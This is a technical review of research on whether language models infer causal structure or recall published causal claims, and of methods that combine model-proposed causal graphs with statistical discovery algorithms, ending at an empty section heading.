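When GPT-4 drew its almost perfect graph of the Asia network, it may have worked out how smoking, infection and X-ray results are related, or it may have reproduced the published graph from its training text. The difference matters to a scientist with a new problem, which has no published graph to reproduce.

### Three ways to reach the same arrow

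A language model could recall a published causal claim. For example, the statement that smoking causes lung cancer appears thousands of times in the training text, so a model can repeat it without any reasoning.

A model could also infer a plausible relation from the meanings of the variable names. A model trained on no studies of bus delays might still predict that a bus that leaves late will arrive late.

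A model could also infer causal structure from data, or from stated facts about which variables are independent. If told that A and C are unrelated but that each is correlated with B, it could conclude that both causal arrows point to B without knowing what the letters represent. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) makes the main distinction here, between empirical knowledge of causes, which depends on what the training text covers, and the formal skill of inferring causation from correlations.

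| Ability | Evidence for it | Evidence that doesn't settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | The model supplies details nobody could guess, such as every variable in a named data set | A correct arrow between two familiar variables |
| Inference from meaning | The model is accurate about relations that its training text does not contain | Accuracy on a new graph made of familiar relations |
| Inference from data or independences | Answers follow the evidence when the names are meaningless or when the evidence contradicts common belief | Correct answers where evidence and belief agree |

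The boundary between recall and inference from meaning is blurred. A model that gets the bus question right has probably read about late trains.

### The "causal parrots" argument

*Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) argues that language models cannot be causal and tries to explain why they sometimes seem to be. The explanation uses structural causal models, which are sets of equations describing how each variable depends on its causes, and defines a "meta" version whose variables encode causal facts about other such models.

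Doctors have observed that alcohol damages the liver and have written about it, so statements about alcohol and liver damage appear together in text in a predictable way. A program that learns only these correlations between statements will give the right answer about alcohol without learning anything about the liver itself. Zečević and colleagues conjecture that something like this happened wherever a model has succeeded at causal inference. The models would then be parrots, reciting causal knowledge from their training text, and the paper's experiments suggest that the models of the time did even this poorly.

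The causal parrot conjecture, that language models repeat causal relations from their training text, is about where an answer comes from, not whether it is right. A medical student who has only read about livers can still draw a useful causal graph. The conjecture is hard to refute for a closed model, because outsiders cannot show that a given relation was missing from the training text. *A Critical Review of Causal Reasoning Benchmarks for Large Language Models* (2024) collected 39 data sets and tasks and found that a significant proportion of them measure only what a model could do by repeating its training text.

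### Reasoning from stated independences

One way to rule out recitation is to ask about variables that have no meaning. Jin, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?*, built a test of this kind called Corr2Cause, with more than 200,000 items. Each one describes which variables are correlated or independent and asks whether a causal claim follows. Two simple cases show what this requires, assuming that there are no hidden variables:

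- A and C are each correlated with B but not with each other. Does A affect B? Yes, because only a collider, A→B←C, fits these facts.
- All three are correlated, but A and C are independent given B. Does A affect B? That doesn't follow. The chain A→B→C fits, but so does the reversed chain, in which B affects A.

A claim is valid only if it holds in every graph that fits the stated facts. *Causal Reasoning in Pieces* (2025) points out that a model must therefore recover the whole Markov equivalence class, not just one plausible graph.

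Jin and colleagues tested 17 models, which scored close to random. Further training on examples helped only when the variable names and phrasing resembled those in the examples. Renaming the variables leaves the logic unchanged, so these models had probably learned surface patterns.

Corr2Cause is still in use. *Towards a Universal Causal Reasoner* (2026) includes it as a test that separates causal inference from retrieving common sense. *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* (2026) reports that GPT-4 scored an F1 of 29.1 out of 100 when prompted directly, averaged over six types of causal relation. Another method in the comparison reached 92.0, and models of every size did substantially better inside an optimisation loop than when they answered directly. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so its score is weak evidence about models that reason at length before they answer.

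Failing this test also matters less in practice than it may seem, because a scientist who knows which variables are independent can give that information to the PC algorithm, which solves both of the cases above mechanically. PC lacks knowledge of what the variables represent, which Corr2Cause excludes by design.

### Counting claims in the training text

If models mostly recite, they should do better on claims that appear more often in their training text. Feng, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *From Pre-training Corpora to Large Language Models*, tested this on OLMo and BLOOM, two open models whose training text is public and searchable. They counted how often the text says that A causes B, then asked versions of the models with about 7 billion parameters whether A causes B.

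The models were more accurate on more frequent claims. Feng and colleagues sorted the relations from six published graphs into bands by frequency, and the rank correlation between frequency and F1 was 0.9 for both models. Because this correlation uses averages for only a few bands, it overstates how well frequency predicts the answer to any single question. The relationship was also sometimes far from linear. For BLOOM on pairs from CauseNet, a large collection of causal claims extracted from web pages, the rank correlation was 0.81 but the linear correlation was only 0.07.

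A model's confidence in a true causal relation also tended to fall as the reversed claim became more common in the training text relative to the true one. Feng and colleagues measured confidence as the share of repeated answers that were "yes". In OLMo's training text, the claim that smoking causes lung cancer appears 13,652 times and the reverse appears 99 times. These counts are rough, because a search can miss paraphrases and the looser searches also return false hits. One search for the reversed smoking claim found a passage that lists smoking among the causes of lung cancer.

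These results are correlations, and they may be confounded. People write more often about relations that are well established and easy to understand, and a model might find those easier for reasons unrelated to repetition. To test the effect of repetition directly, Feng and colleagues made up 100 causal relations between nonexistent things, such as "blaonge" and "goloneke", inserted them into 100,000 documents 0, 10, 100 or 1,000 times each, and trained OLMo further on the documents. Accuracy rose with every increase in frequency. In another version, each true relation appeared 1,000 times, and the researchers varied the number of statements that reversed or denied it. The model's confidence in the true relation generally fell as they added more of these statements.

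The invented words have no meaning to reason from, so the model was recalling the answers, and repetition strengthened that recall. The experiment shows that repetition alone can produce correct causal answers, but not that it accounts for every correct answer about real variables.

Another result from Feng and colleagues is hard to explain by recitation alone. They asked six models whether causal relations held, with and without a scenario describing the circumstances. For example, rain causes flooding during a monsoon in a city with poor drainage, but usually not during a light shower in a city with good drains. GPT-4o answered yes for 69% of the relations with no scenario, 92% with a favourable one and 27% with an unfavourable one, and the other five models' answers shifted in the same directions. A model that only repeated stock claims would have given the same answer each time. However,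 GPT-4o also generated the scenarios, and a scenario that mentions light rain and good drains nearly reveals the answer.

### Completing a published graph

Researchers can't search the training text of closed models, so they test the models' memory by giving them part of a document and asking for the rest. Feng and colleagues cite an earlier test by Kıcıman and colleagues in which GPT-4, given part of the Tübingen collection of cause-and-effect pairs, recovered 61% of the rest.

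Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues (2025), in *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks*, adapted the idea to causal graphs. They used three tests, each of which gives the model the name of the data set:

1. The model receives some of the variables, or none, and must list the others.
2. It receives all the variables and some of the arrows, or none, and must list the other arrows.
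3. It receives one part of the graph, with its variables and arrows, and must complete both.

They ran these tests on six older graphs from a widely used online repository and on four newer ones that experts helped build. The newer graphs appeared after the training text for the study's version of GPT-4 ended in 2021. Their subjects are Alzheimer's disease, the effects of COVID-19 on the lungs, its wider complications, and bus delays in Sweden. The table gives F1 scores for the first two tests when the model received no variables or arrows as hints. The last column shows how well GPT-4 did in ordinary use, with breadth-first search. The scores for Asia and Child in that column come from Jiralerspong and colleagues, who used a later version of GPT-4.

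| Graph | Variables | Listing the variables | Listing the arrows | Breadth-first search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | 8 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Cancer | 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
| Earthquake | 5 | 0.60 | 1.00 | – |
| Child | 20 | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Insurance | 27 | 0.06 | 0.36 | – |
| Alarm | 37 | 1.00 | 0.49 | – |
| Alzheimer's (new) | 11 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.56 |
| COVID-19, lungs (new) | 11 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
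| Bus delays (new) | 11 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.31 |
| COVID-19, complications (new) | 63 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.05 |

Given only the names of the variables and the data set, the model reproduced the arrows in the Asia, Cancer and Earthquake graphs perfectly but found none of the arrows in the new graphs. Srivastava and colleagues conclude that models have probably memorised the older graphs.

The perfect scores for arrows are weaker evidence of recitation than they look. Cancer has only four arrows, which run from pollution and smoking to cancer and from cancer to an X-ray result and shortness of breath. A model could get these right from the variables' names alone. The variable lists are stronger evidence. The model listed all 37 variables of Alarm, a patient-monitoring network, and no one could infer those from the network's name.

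A score of zero is also weak evidence of what the model can infer, because a prompt that asks for the remaining arrows of a named data set seems to test whether the model recognises the data set. With breadth-first search, GPT-4 found 47% of the arrows in the Alzheimer's graph and 45% of those in the COVID-19 lung graph, so it clearly had relevant knowledge. Some scores are erratic too. On Child, the model listed every variable without hints, but its F1 fell to 0.11 when the researchers gave it a quarter of them.

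GPT-4 drew much better graphs for Asia than for the new subjects. Memory probably explains part of the gap, but the new graphs may also be harder. For example, the five experts who built the Alzheimer's graph disagreed substantially, and the final version kept any arrow that at least two of them supported. GPT-4 also scored lower on Child than on two of the new graphs, even though Child is an old graph whose variables it could list in full, so memory alone doesn't explain the scores.

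Srivastava and colleagues also tested GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.1, which came out after the new graphs and could have learned from them. GPT-4 Turbo did better than the earlier model on the Alzheimer's graph and slightly worse on the COVID-19 lung graph. A model may not memorise a graph that appears only a few times in its training text, which would fit Feng and colleagues' findings on repetition.

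### Evidence of more than recall

In *DMCD*, KaPatel, Nikiforova and colleagues (2026) report the most direct evidence against memorisation in a recent model. In their method, GPT-5.2 drafts a causal graph from descriptions of the variables, then revises it after statistical tests on data. They asked the model to complete a distinctive sentence from each paper that introduced one of their benchmarks, and it made up a wrong ending every time. When they gave it the description of each data set's variables and asked which paper had published the graph, it either could not answer or named the wrong paper.

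For the Tennessee Eastman Process, a simulated chemical plant with 33 variables, they then replaced the descriptions with neutral names such as X1 and X2, which are also the names in the published graph. F1 fell from 0.21 to 0.07, so the model was not reproducing that graph from memory. In the other data sets, about the weather and computer systems, they kept the meaning but removed the familiar wording by giving the variables neutral names, rewriting the descriptions and leaving out the data set's name. F1 rose from 0.75 to 0.79 on the weather data and reached 0.88 on one of the computer data sets, but fell from 0.61 to 0.49 on another.

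This is good evidence that GPT-5.2 did not need to have memorised these graphs. It is weaker evidence of reasoning, because a model given a reworded description of sunlight and air temperature can still recall that sunlight warms the air. The results on computer systems are more persuasive, since few texts describe how the processes on one company's servers affect each other. However, the scores are for the whole method, and the statistical tests may account for part of them. The tests for memorisation also come from the method's developers.

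Kitson and Constantinou looked for signs of memorisation in their own results on disguised networks. They had a language model rate how easily someone could identify each network, then checked whether the more recognisable networks gained more from combining the models' graphs with data. The gains were no larger for those networks, or for networks whose descriptions seemed to reveal more causal information. They consider this inconclusive because the ratings are a language model's judgements, not measurements.

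A cleaner approach is to create graphs that nobody has published. Li and Russo (2026), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Causal Discovery*, do this with CauseNet:

1. A program generates a random graph without cycles, whose variables have no names.
2. It searches CauseNet for sets of real concepts connected in exactly the same pattern. Two concepts must have an arrow between them in CauseNet if the random graph has one there, and must not have one otherwise.
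3. There can be millions of matches, so the program ranks them. It favours concepts that are close in meaning, such as virus, fever and fatigue, and avoids vague ones such as "problem".
4. The best match supplies the names, and the result becomes the reference graph.

Li and Russo made 54 graphs in this way and tested breadth-first search on them, using Gemini 2.5 Flash and no data.

| Variables | F1, language model | F1, random graph | Hamming distance, language model |
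|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.63 | 0.31 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 13.3 |
| 15 | 0.36 | 0.12 | 18.8 |

The model did two to three times as well as random guessing on graphs that it could not have memorised whole. But it could still have read every relation in them, because CauseNet comes from the web. Another language model, which was given the true graph, wrote the descriptions of the variables, and Li and Russo acknowledge that this gives the tested model more information than it would have in practice. Some of the arrows counted as false may be real relations that CauseNet doesn't contain, which would make the model's score too low.

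The Hamming distances are less encouraging. On the two larger sizes, the language model's graphs had more errors than those from NOTEARS-MLP, a statistical method that found almost no arrows in this test and had distances of 12.6 and 17.0. Identifying many separate relations was not enough to produce an accurate graph.

### When the evidence contradicts common belief

Recall and reasoning usually lead to the same answer, because most common beliefs about causes are right. They lead to different answers when a researcher constructs a case in which the familiar answer is wrong. *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses invented data about a drink that was either good or bad for health and was called "HealthPlus" or "UltraSugar". The name had no effect on health in the data. Three models had to determine whether the drink was beneficial.

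| Name of the drink | Effect in the data | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthPlus | Beneficial | Beneficial | Beneficial | Beneficial |
| UltraSugar | Beneficial | Harmful | Harmful | Beneficial |
| HealthPlus | Harmful | Beneficial | Beneficial | Beneficial |
| UltraSugar | Harmful | Harmful | Harmful | Beneficial |

GPT-4o and Gemini judged the drink by its name every time, and Claude called it beneficial whatever the name or the data. Each model was right in two cases out of four. This is a single scenario with older models, but it shows why an ordinary benchmark can mislead. If Du and colleagues had used only the two cases in which the name matched the effect, GPT-4o and Gemini would have scored perfectly without using the data.

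The scenario illustrates a larger benchmark called CausalPitfalls, which has 75 questions and 75 invented data sets about problems such as confounding and selection bias. The best of ten models, o4-mini, earned 41% of the available marks when it read the data directly and 43% when it could write and run code. GPT-4.1 improved more with code, from 25% to 37%.

The amount of help in the question made a bigger difference. In one group of questions, the easiest version names the confounder and asks for an adjustment, while the hardest asks only whether the treatment affects the outcome. Across all the challenges, o4-mini's score without code fell from 61% on the easiest versions to 18% on the hardest. It could often carry out a specified analysis, but it rarely identified which analysis the problem needed. GPT-4o marked the answers, and its marks differed from human graders' by an average of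 11% of the available points.

A model can take in the evidence and still give the wrong answer. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) used questions whose stated facts go against common sense, taken from CLadder, a set of causal reasoning problems. The models' yes-or-no answers were right about 50% of the time, no better than guessing. But in about 97% of cases, a probe (a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity) could identify the answer that followed from the stated facts. A scientist sees only the answer, so the error still matters in practice, though it may be easier to fix than missing knowledge.

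Tests that let an AI agent analyse data at length are closer to scientific work. *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* (Chauhan, 2026) describes Synthetic Universes, a set of paired simulated worlds. One world in each pair follows a familiar law, and its "twisted twin" follows a slightly different one. In the twin of ordinary gravity, for example, the force weakens with distance to the power of 2.3 instead of 2. The agent, a version of Claude Code with scientific Python tools, receives a table of observations with neutral variable names and has to find the law.

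Bayes' rule shows how much evidence it should take to abandon a familiar law F for a twisted law T, given data D:

P(T | D) / P(F | D) = [P(D | T) / P(D | F)] × [P(T) / P(F)].

If the familiar law starts out 99 times as probable as the twisted one, the data must favour the twisted law by more than 99 to 1 before it becomes the more probable of the two. It is therefore reasonable to start with a strong belief in Newton's law, but it would be a mistake to keep that belief when the data decisively favour the twisted law.

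Chauhan checked whether each proposed law predicted new observations and, separately, whether it matched the mechanism that had generated them. Of 20 altered worlds, the agent predicted new observations in 8, recovered the mechanism in 5, and did both in only 2.

The results for gravity and drag were almost opposite. In the altered gravity worlds, the agent recovered the exponent in four of five cases, though only one of its laws predicted well over long periods. In one run, it noticed that the orbit was slowly rotating, used this to reject the familiar exponent of 2, and arrived at about 2.30. A model reciting Newton could not have done that, so this is clear evidence that the agent inferred the exponent from data.

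In the altered drag worlds, all five laws predicted well but only one was right. In one run, the agent's own analysis gave an exponent of about 1.54, close to the true value of 1.6, but the agent reported the familiar linear law because it was simpler. That law still passed the prediction check, but it would do worse at speeds far outside the tested range, where a scientist might want to use it.

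These numbers do not show that familiar beliefs caused the failures. Chauhan had graded only 22 of the 60 planned trials when the paper came out. The agent passed both checks in the two trials that used familiar worlds, but two are too few for a useful comparison with the altered worlds. Some of the observations may also have been too limited to distinguish the two laws, and the analysis that would have tested this was incomplete. The benchmark was also flawed, because agents kept finding an unintended conserved quantity in one family of worlds.

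### How far recall is useful

Srivastava and colleagues offer a sensible reply to the parrots argument. Most studies combine familiar variables with new ones, so a model that had only memorised science could still save the scientist time by filling in the relations among the familiar ones. They also found that giving GPT-4's graph to a discovery algorithm improved the results on most of their new graphs. Feng and colleagues likewise note that recalled relations can help statistical methods. It makes little difference whether the model reasoned if the task is to draft the uncontroversial part of a graph.

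But the benefit shrinks quickly as new variables are added. If three of the variables in a 12-variable graph are new, 30 of its 66 pairs include at least one of them, and the literature may contain nothing about any of those 30 pairs.

*Comparing Observational Exposure-Phenotype Correlations With Large Language Model Predictions*, by Patel, Manrai and colleagues, suggests some limits of this kind of knowledge. They took 1,500 pairs from a large US health survey, each linking an exposure, such as a chemical or a food, with a bodily trait. They asked an OpenAI model (the abstract mentions both GPT-4o and o1) to predict whether the two would rise together or move in opposite directions, and to rate the strength of the evidence.

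The model rated the evidence as high for only 23 of the 1,500 pairs, and on those it agreed with the survey about the direction 73% of the time, plus or minus about 18 percentage points. It rated the evidence as borderline for 1,233 pairs, where agreement was 12%, no better than chance. Chance would normally be about 50% with two directions, so the model may often have predicted no direction. The survey measures associations, not causal effects, so disagreeing with it isn't always an error. The ratings were still informative, but they put more than four-fifths of the pairs in the group where the model's predictions were of no use.

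The model also gave references, but the researchers could not verify 41% of them. This removes much of the value of recalling the literature, which is useful partly because a scientist can look up the study behind a claim and see who took part and what the authors adjusted for. If the reference doesn't exist, the scientist has to search for the evidence from scratch.

Repetition is a poor guide to truth when the literature is wrong. In the public training texts that Feng and colleagues searched, exact statements of correct causal relations were on average 12 times as common as those of incorrect ones. But they counted mostly common-sense relations, on which writers rarely disagree. In research, a claim can circulate for decades before a good trial overturns it, and the older papers stay in the training text. If repetition drives the answer, as it did with the invented words, a model could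 keep giving the old claim for some time after specialists have dropped it.

Recall is least useful when a scientist is testing an accepted claim that is in doubt. Suppose earlier papers report that a supplement prevents heart disease, but a researcher suspects they failed to adjust for income. A model that has learned from those papers will probably draw an arrow from the supplement to heart disease. That arrow repeats the claim under test, so treating it as support would count the same papers twice.

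## How are a model's claims combined with data?

Language models often propose causal links that don't exist, so most recent methods combine their claims with a data set. The methods differ mainly in what happens when the two disagree. Zheng and colleagues object to using a model's output to construct the graph at all. The designs below all do so, and are ordered from least to most room for data to overrule the model.

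| Design | What the model decides | What data can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Hard constraint | Whether an arrow exists, and which way it points | Nothing about that arrow |
| Fixed causal order | Which way any arrow may point | Which arrows exist |
| Starting graph | Where the search begins | Any arrow whose removal or reversal improves the score |
| Soft prior | How probable each arrow is beforehand | Any arrow, if the evidence against it is strong enough |
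| Orienting open edges | Only the directions that data leave open | Everything else |

### Hard constraints

A hard constraint is a claim that the discovery algorithm must obey regardless of the data. Some hard constraints are harmless, such as one that forbids an arrow from height to sex. But a false one can cause errors in parts of the graph that it doesn't directly constrain.

*From Guess2Graph* (Hiremath, Janzing and colleagues, 2025) works through a case with four variables. Suppose that smoking causes stained teeth, lung disease and heart disease, and that nothing else links the three. An expert wrongly says that smoking is unrelated to all of them, and this claim is imposed as a constraint on the PC algorithm. PC would normally compare people with the same smoking habits, find that stained teeth don't predict heart disease among them, and remove the edge between the two. But PC controls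 only for variables that still share an edge with one of the pair, and the constraint has removed all of smoking's edges, so PC never makes that comparison. Even with unlimited data and perfect tests, it joins stained teeth, lung disease and heart disease to one another, producing a graph with three false edges and none of the three true ones.

### A fixed order or a starting graph

Researchers can take a fixed causal order of the variables from the model and use data to determine which arrows exist. The order that Vashishtha and colleagues extract from triplets of variables can serve this purpose. Fixing the order greatly narrows the search, since only 2<sup>6</sup> = 64 of the 543 possible graphs of four variables fit a given order. If the order is right, it also gives the direction of every arrow that the data alone could not orient.

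A wrong order adds false arrows as well as reversing true ones. Suppose that, in the basketball example, the order puts height before its two causes, sex and childhood nutrition. The algorithm must then draw arrows from height to both. Sex and nutrition become dependent once height is known, so the algorithm also needs an arrow between them to fit the data. Without the imposed order, the search would have selected the simpler, correct graph with only two arrows.

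In *Mitigating Prior Errors in Causal Structure Learning*, Chen, Ban and colleagues (2023) prove that claims that reverse cause and effect, unlike other errors, increase the number of "quasi-circles", which are certain closed patterns of arrows. They use this increase to find and discard the false claims. However, if reversing an arrow gives a Markov equivalent graph, the algorithm needs no extra arrows to fit the data, so the number of quasi-circles should not increase.

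Using the model's graph as a starting point gives data more influence, because the search can remove or reverse any arrow in it. *CauTion* (Peng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method of this kind called CauScientist. It starts from either the model's graph or an algorithm's graph, whichever has the better Bayesian information criterion (BIC). The model then suggests changes, and the program keeps those that improve the score. But such a search can stop at a graph that no single change improves, even if a better graph exists. It also does not reverse an arrow when both directions score equally well, so the model's first guess about that arrow remains.

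### How much evidence outweighs a soft prior

A soft prior makes some graphs more probable beforehand without excluding the others. In logarithms, the form of Bayes' rule used earlier for familiar and twisted laws becomes

log posterior odds = log-likelihood ratio + log prior odds.

The likelihood ratio compares how probable the data are under two graphs. Each likelihood is an average over the graph's possible parameter values, and the BIC approximates that average.

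Suppose a model gives an arrow a 90% chance of existing. The prior odds are 9 to 1, so the log prior odds are ln 9, or about 2.2. If the data favour the graph without the arrow by a log-likelihood ratio of 5, the log posterior odds are 2.2 − 5 = −2.8. The posterior odds are about 0.06 to 1, so the probability of the arrow falls from 90% to about 6%.

The amount of data needed to correct a model's mistake depends on the kind of mistake. If the model wrongly rejects a true arrow, the evidence for that arrow grows in proportion to the sample size. By the BIC, a partial correlation of 0.2 outweighs a 90% prior against the arrow after roughly 200 rows. If the model proposes a false arrow, the evidence against it grows much more slowly, because the larger graph fits the data just as well and is penalized only for its complexity. An unnecessary arrow that adds one parameter lowers the graph's log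 score by about (ln n − 1)/2 on average, which reaches 5 only at about 60,000 rows. With 1,000 rows, a false arrow with a 90% prior in its favor would typically still have a probability of about one in three. Language models tend to propose too many arrows, so soft priors are slowest to correct their most common mistake.

The strength of the prior matters even more. *Integrating Large Language Model for Improved Causal Discovery* (Ban, Chen and colleagues, 2023) turns a model's answers into claims that one variable affects another, without specifying whether the effect is direct. It describes both hard and soft ways of adding these claims to a score-based search. *Causal Structure Learning Supervised by Large Language Model* (2023), by the same group, sets the prior probability of a claim at 0.99999 in its soft version, a log-odds of 11.5. With that prior, it would take about 27 billion rows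 of data to bring a false arrow that adds one parameter down to even odds, so in that case the soft prior acts almost like a hard constraint. In categorical data, one arrow can add many parameters, and correcting it then takes far fewer rows. With four extra parameters, under a thousand rows would be enough.

Hard constraints did better than soft ones in that group's later experiments, the reverse of the result with the earlier framework. The researchers attribute the change to the quality of the claims. Soft constraints can let the data override claims that strongly conflict with it, which helps when many claims are wrong but hurts when nearly all are right. A scientist with a new problem usually doesn't know which situation applies.

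### Objections to soft priors

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support* that adding a model's claims to the score undermines the search. Ordinary scores are sums with one term for each variable and its direct causes, so the program can test a new arrow by recalculating a single term. A claim that drinking affects death by some route can't be split up this way because it depends on the whole graph. They also point out that when a false claim is included, a change that improves the fit to the data can make the score worse.

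The first point applies to claims about routes, but a prior on single arrows splits in the same way as the score. The second is true of any prior, and it matters less as data accumulate. Hiremath and colleagues, summarising the same analysis, also object that the data term grows with the sample size while the prior term stays fixed, but this is how Bayes' rule lets evidence outweigh a prior. The objection is fair when the added term is an arbitrary bonus for agreeing with the model instead of the logarithm of a probability.

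Their criticism is stronger for methods based on independence tests. Some of these methods subtract a number from the test statistic when the model predicts an arrow. The statistic then no longer follows the distribution the test assumes, so the actual error rate may be quite different from the nominal 5%.

*KG-SoftMAP* (2026) more cautiously adds a prior of finite strength to a standard score for discrete data, so the search can still reject an edge. The experiments include deliberately corrupted priors and uninformative ones, which show how performance changes as the claims get worse. Such tests are worth running for any soft prior, because a good result with accurate claims is weak evidence of how the method would perform with bad ones.

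### Directions that data cannot correct

Now suppose that the model assigns a 90% probability to X causing Y, and that the graph with Y→X is equivalent, as in the invented survey of drinking and sleep. Both graphs make the data equally probable, so the log-likelihood ratio is zero and the log posterior odds are 0 + 2.2. The probability of X→Y stays at 90% however many rows the survey has.

Researchers often consult a language model because their data cannot determine the direction of some causal links. The same data therefore cannot correct the model's errors about those directions. If the model gives them 90% confidence but is right about only 70% of them, the finished analysis will still show 90% confidence. A larger sample of the same kind would not help, but an experiment, the dates of events or the shape of the noise could.

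Several methods nevertheless use the model only to decide the direction of edges, with good reason. *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* (2026) cites evidence that language models are fairly good at telling cause from effect but struggle to tell causation from correlation. In its method, discovery algorithms decide which edges exist, and the model mainly orients them. Kitson and Constantinou's results are consistent with this, since 96% of the true edges in their merged graphs had the right direction.

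*Causal Discovery with Language Models as Imperfect Experts* (Long, Piché and colleagues, 2023) describes a method meant to limit the harm from wrong answers. It starts with a class of equivalent graphs and asks the model only about edges whose direction varies within the class. Some combinations of answers can be ruled out because they would create a cycle or a new collider, which provides a partial check on the answers.

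Suppose the three equivalent graphs A→B→C, A←B←C and A←B→C are equally likely beforehand, and the model independently gets each direction wrong with a probability of 10%.

- **It answers A→B and B→C.** The first graph now has a probability of 89%, the fork about 10% and the reversed chain about 1%.
- **It answers A→B and C→B.** At least one answer must be wrong, because together they would make B a collider. The two chains get 47% each and the fork 5%.

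The check shows that the second pair of answers is inconsistent, but not which answer to reject. The first pair is consistent but could still be wrong.

Long and colleagues then accept directions one at a time until the estimated risk of having excluded the true graph passes a chosen limit. This worked well with simulated experts whose error rates matched the method's assumptions, but less well with two versions of GPT-3.5. The models' answers moved the graphs closer to the truth overall, but the newer version was often overconfident, so the method underestimated the risk. On the Alarm network, the method excluded the true graph even with a strict limit, which the researchers attributed to ambiguous variable descriptions. They had also started from the correct equivalence class, which real data may not provide.

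Hiremath and colleagues use the language model only to choose the order in which the PC algorithm tests edges, so the test results still determine which edges remain. Their method starts with the edges that the model predicts are false, because each edge that PC removes reduces the number of later tests that could remove a true edge by mistake. A wrong prediction can waste tests or cause errors in a small sample, but with unlimited data and reliable tests, the result is the same as without the model.

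One test of this design used Claude Opus 4.1 and 100 rows of a well-known data set about 11 proteins. A version of PC redesigned to make more use of the guesses beat the ordinary algorithms by about 10 percentage points in F1, counting edges without their directions. With simulated experts that did worse than chance, F1 fell by about 8%. The protein graph is a published benchmark, so Claude may have recalled it. This design is the safest described here, but it never uses the model's opinion about the directions that data leave open, so it doesn't help settle them.

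### A hybrid that keeps every edge the model proposes

Srivastava and colleagues tested a simple combination of GPT-4 and PC on their four newer graphs. GPT-4 first draws a graph by breadth-first search. PC then runs as usual but may not remove any edge in GPT-4's graph, even if a test finds the two variables independent. PC also keeps GPT-4's edge directions fixed and then orients the remaining edges. Srivastava and colleagues call GPT-4's graph a prior, but by the definitions used here it is a set of hard constraints.

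The data simulated from each graph are non-linear. The table gives F1 scores for the version with Fisher's z-test, a standard test for linear relationships.

| Graph | PC alone | GPT-4 alone | PC with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, lungs | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Alzheimer's | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Bus delays | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.67 |
| COVID-19, complications | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

Combining GPT-4 with PC gave a better score than either alone on every graph, though the score of 0.07 on the largest graph is still close to useless. On the lung graph, the combination found 16 of the 20 true arrows, while GPT-4 alone found nine and PC alone found one. At least six of the 16 were therefore arrows that neither found alone, possibly because PC's rules can use GPT-4's directions to orient neighbouring edges. Precision fell from 0.90 for GPT-4 alone to 0.64 for the combination.

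The results also depend on the choice of test. With a test that can detect non-linear relationships, the combination scored 0.73 on the Alzheimer's graph but only 0.50 on bus delays, which is worse than PC alone with Fisher's test. A scientist without the true graph would not know which version to use.

Srivastava and colleagues tried to improve accuracy by removing the edges with the least support in the data. Accuracy fell, but their description of the procedure suggests a mistake. They tested each edge for conditional independence, sorted the edges by ascending p-value and removed those at the top of the list. A small p-value is evidence that the variables are dependent, so this would remove the edges that the data support best.

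Their scores fit that reading on two of the three graphs tested. On the lung graph, about 16 of the original 25 arrows were right. Removing half of the arrows left about 12, five of them right, so about 11 of the 13 removed arrows had been correct. Random pruning would have removed about eight correct ones. On the bus-delay graph, about five of the six removed arrows were correct. On the Alzheimer's graph, the procedure did about as well as random pruning. The experiment therefore gives no good reason to keep arrows that fail an independence test.

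Another experiment tested whether it helps to know which arrows are absent. When the researchers gave PC the experts' list of forbidden arrows for bus delays, F1 rose from 0.67 to 0.70. When they instead forbade random pairs that GPT-4 had left unconnected, F1 fell on both graphs they tried. GPT-4 had missed about half of the true arrows in those graphs, so the lack of an arrow in its output was weak evidence that none existed.

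### Letting tests block the model's claims

Li and Russo use Causal ABA (assumption-based argumentation), which treats possible arrows and test results as claims that can contradict one another. Logical rules require the graph to have no cycles and to imply the accepted independences. If no graph satisfies all the test results, the program drops the least credible result, judged mainly by its p-value, and tries again.

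In one example, education and race both affect occupation. One test correctly finds that education and race are independent, but another wrongly finds that they are also independent given occupation, which is a collider. An ordinary PC-style algorithm accepts both results and gets some causal directions wrong. No graph that fits the other tests is consistent with both results, so Causal ABA drops the weaker one and recovers the true graph.

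The version with a language model adds these steps:

1. The model receives the variables' names and descriptions, but no data, and lists arrows that must exist and arrows that cannot.
2. It answers the same prompt five times, and the program keeps only the unanimous claims.
3. A claimed arrow counts only if the independence tests have left an edge between the two variables. The model can therefore orient an edge but can't add one.

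Statistical evidence can overrule a claim in the third step by removing the edge. But once the program accepts a direction, it treats that direction as a hard fact. If several tests together imply the opposite direction, the program drops test results and keeps the model's claim. Li and Russo leave weighing the two kinds of evidence against each other to future work.

The table gives the method's average F1 scores on the 54 CauseNet graphs, with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5,000 simulated rows per graph.

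| Variables | Model alone | PC variant | PC variant with the model's directions | Causal ABA | Causal ABA with the model's directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| 15 | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.65 |

The directions helped both algorithms, and helped most on small graphs. Giving the unanimous claims to the PC variant as plain hard constraints worked almost as well as the argumentation method, and better with 15 variables. This is partly because independence tests had wrongly removed some edges that the model would have oriented correctly.

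The averages don't show the cases in which adding the model's claims lowered F1. When the claims were poor and the test results were good, the average drop was 0.122. The drop was much smaller (0.013 at worst) when the model received only the variables' names, which suggests that the descriptions sometimes misled it. Asking the model five times doesn't protect against this, because a misleading description can produce the same wrong answer every time.

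### Estimating which source to trust

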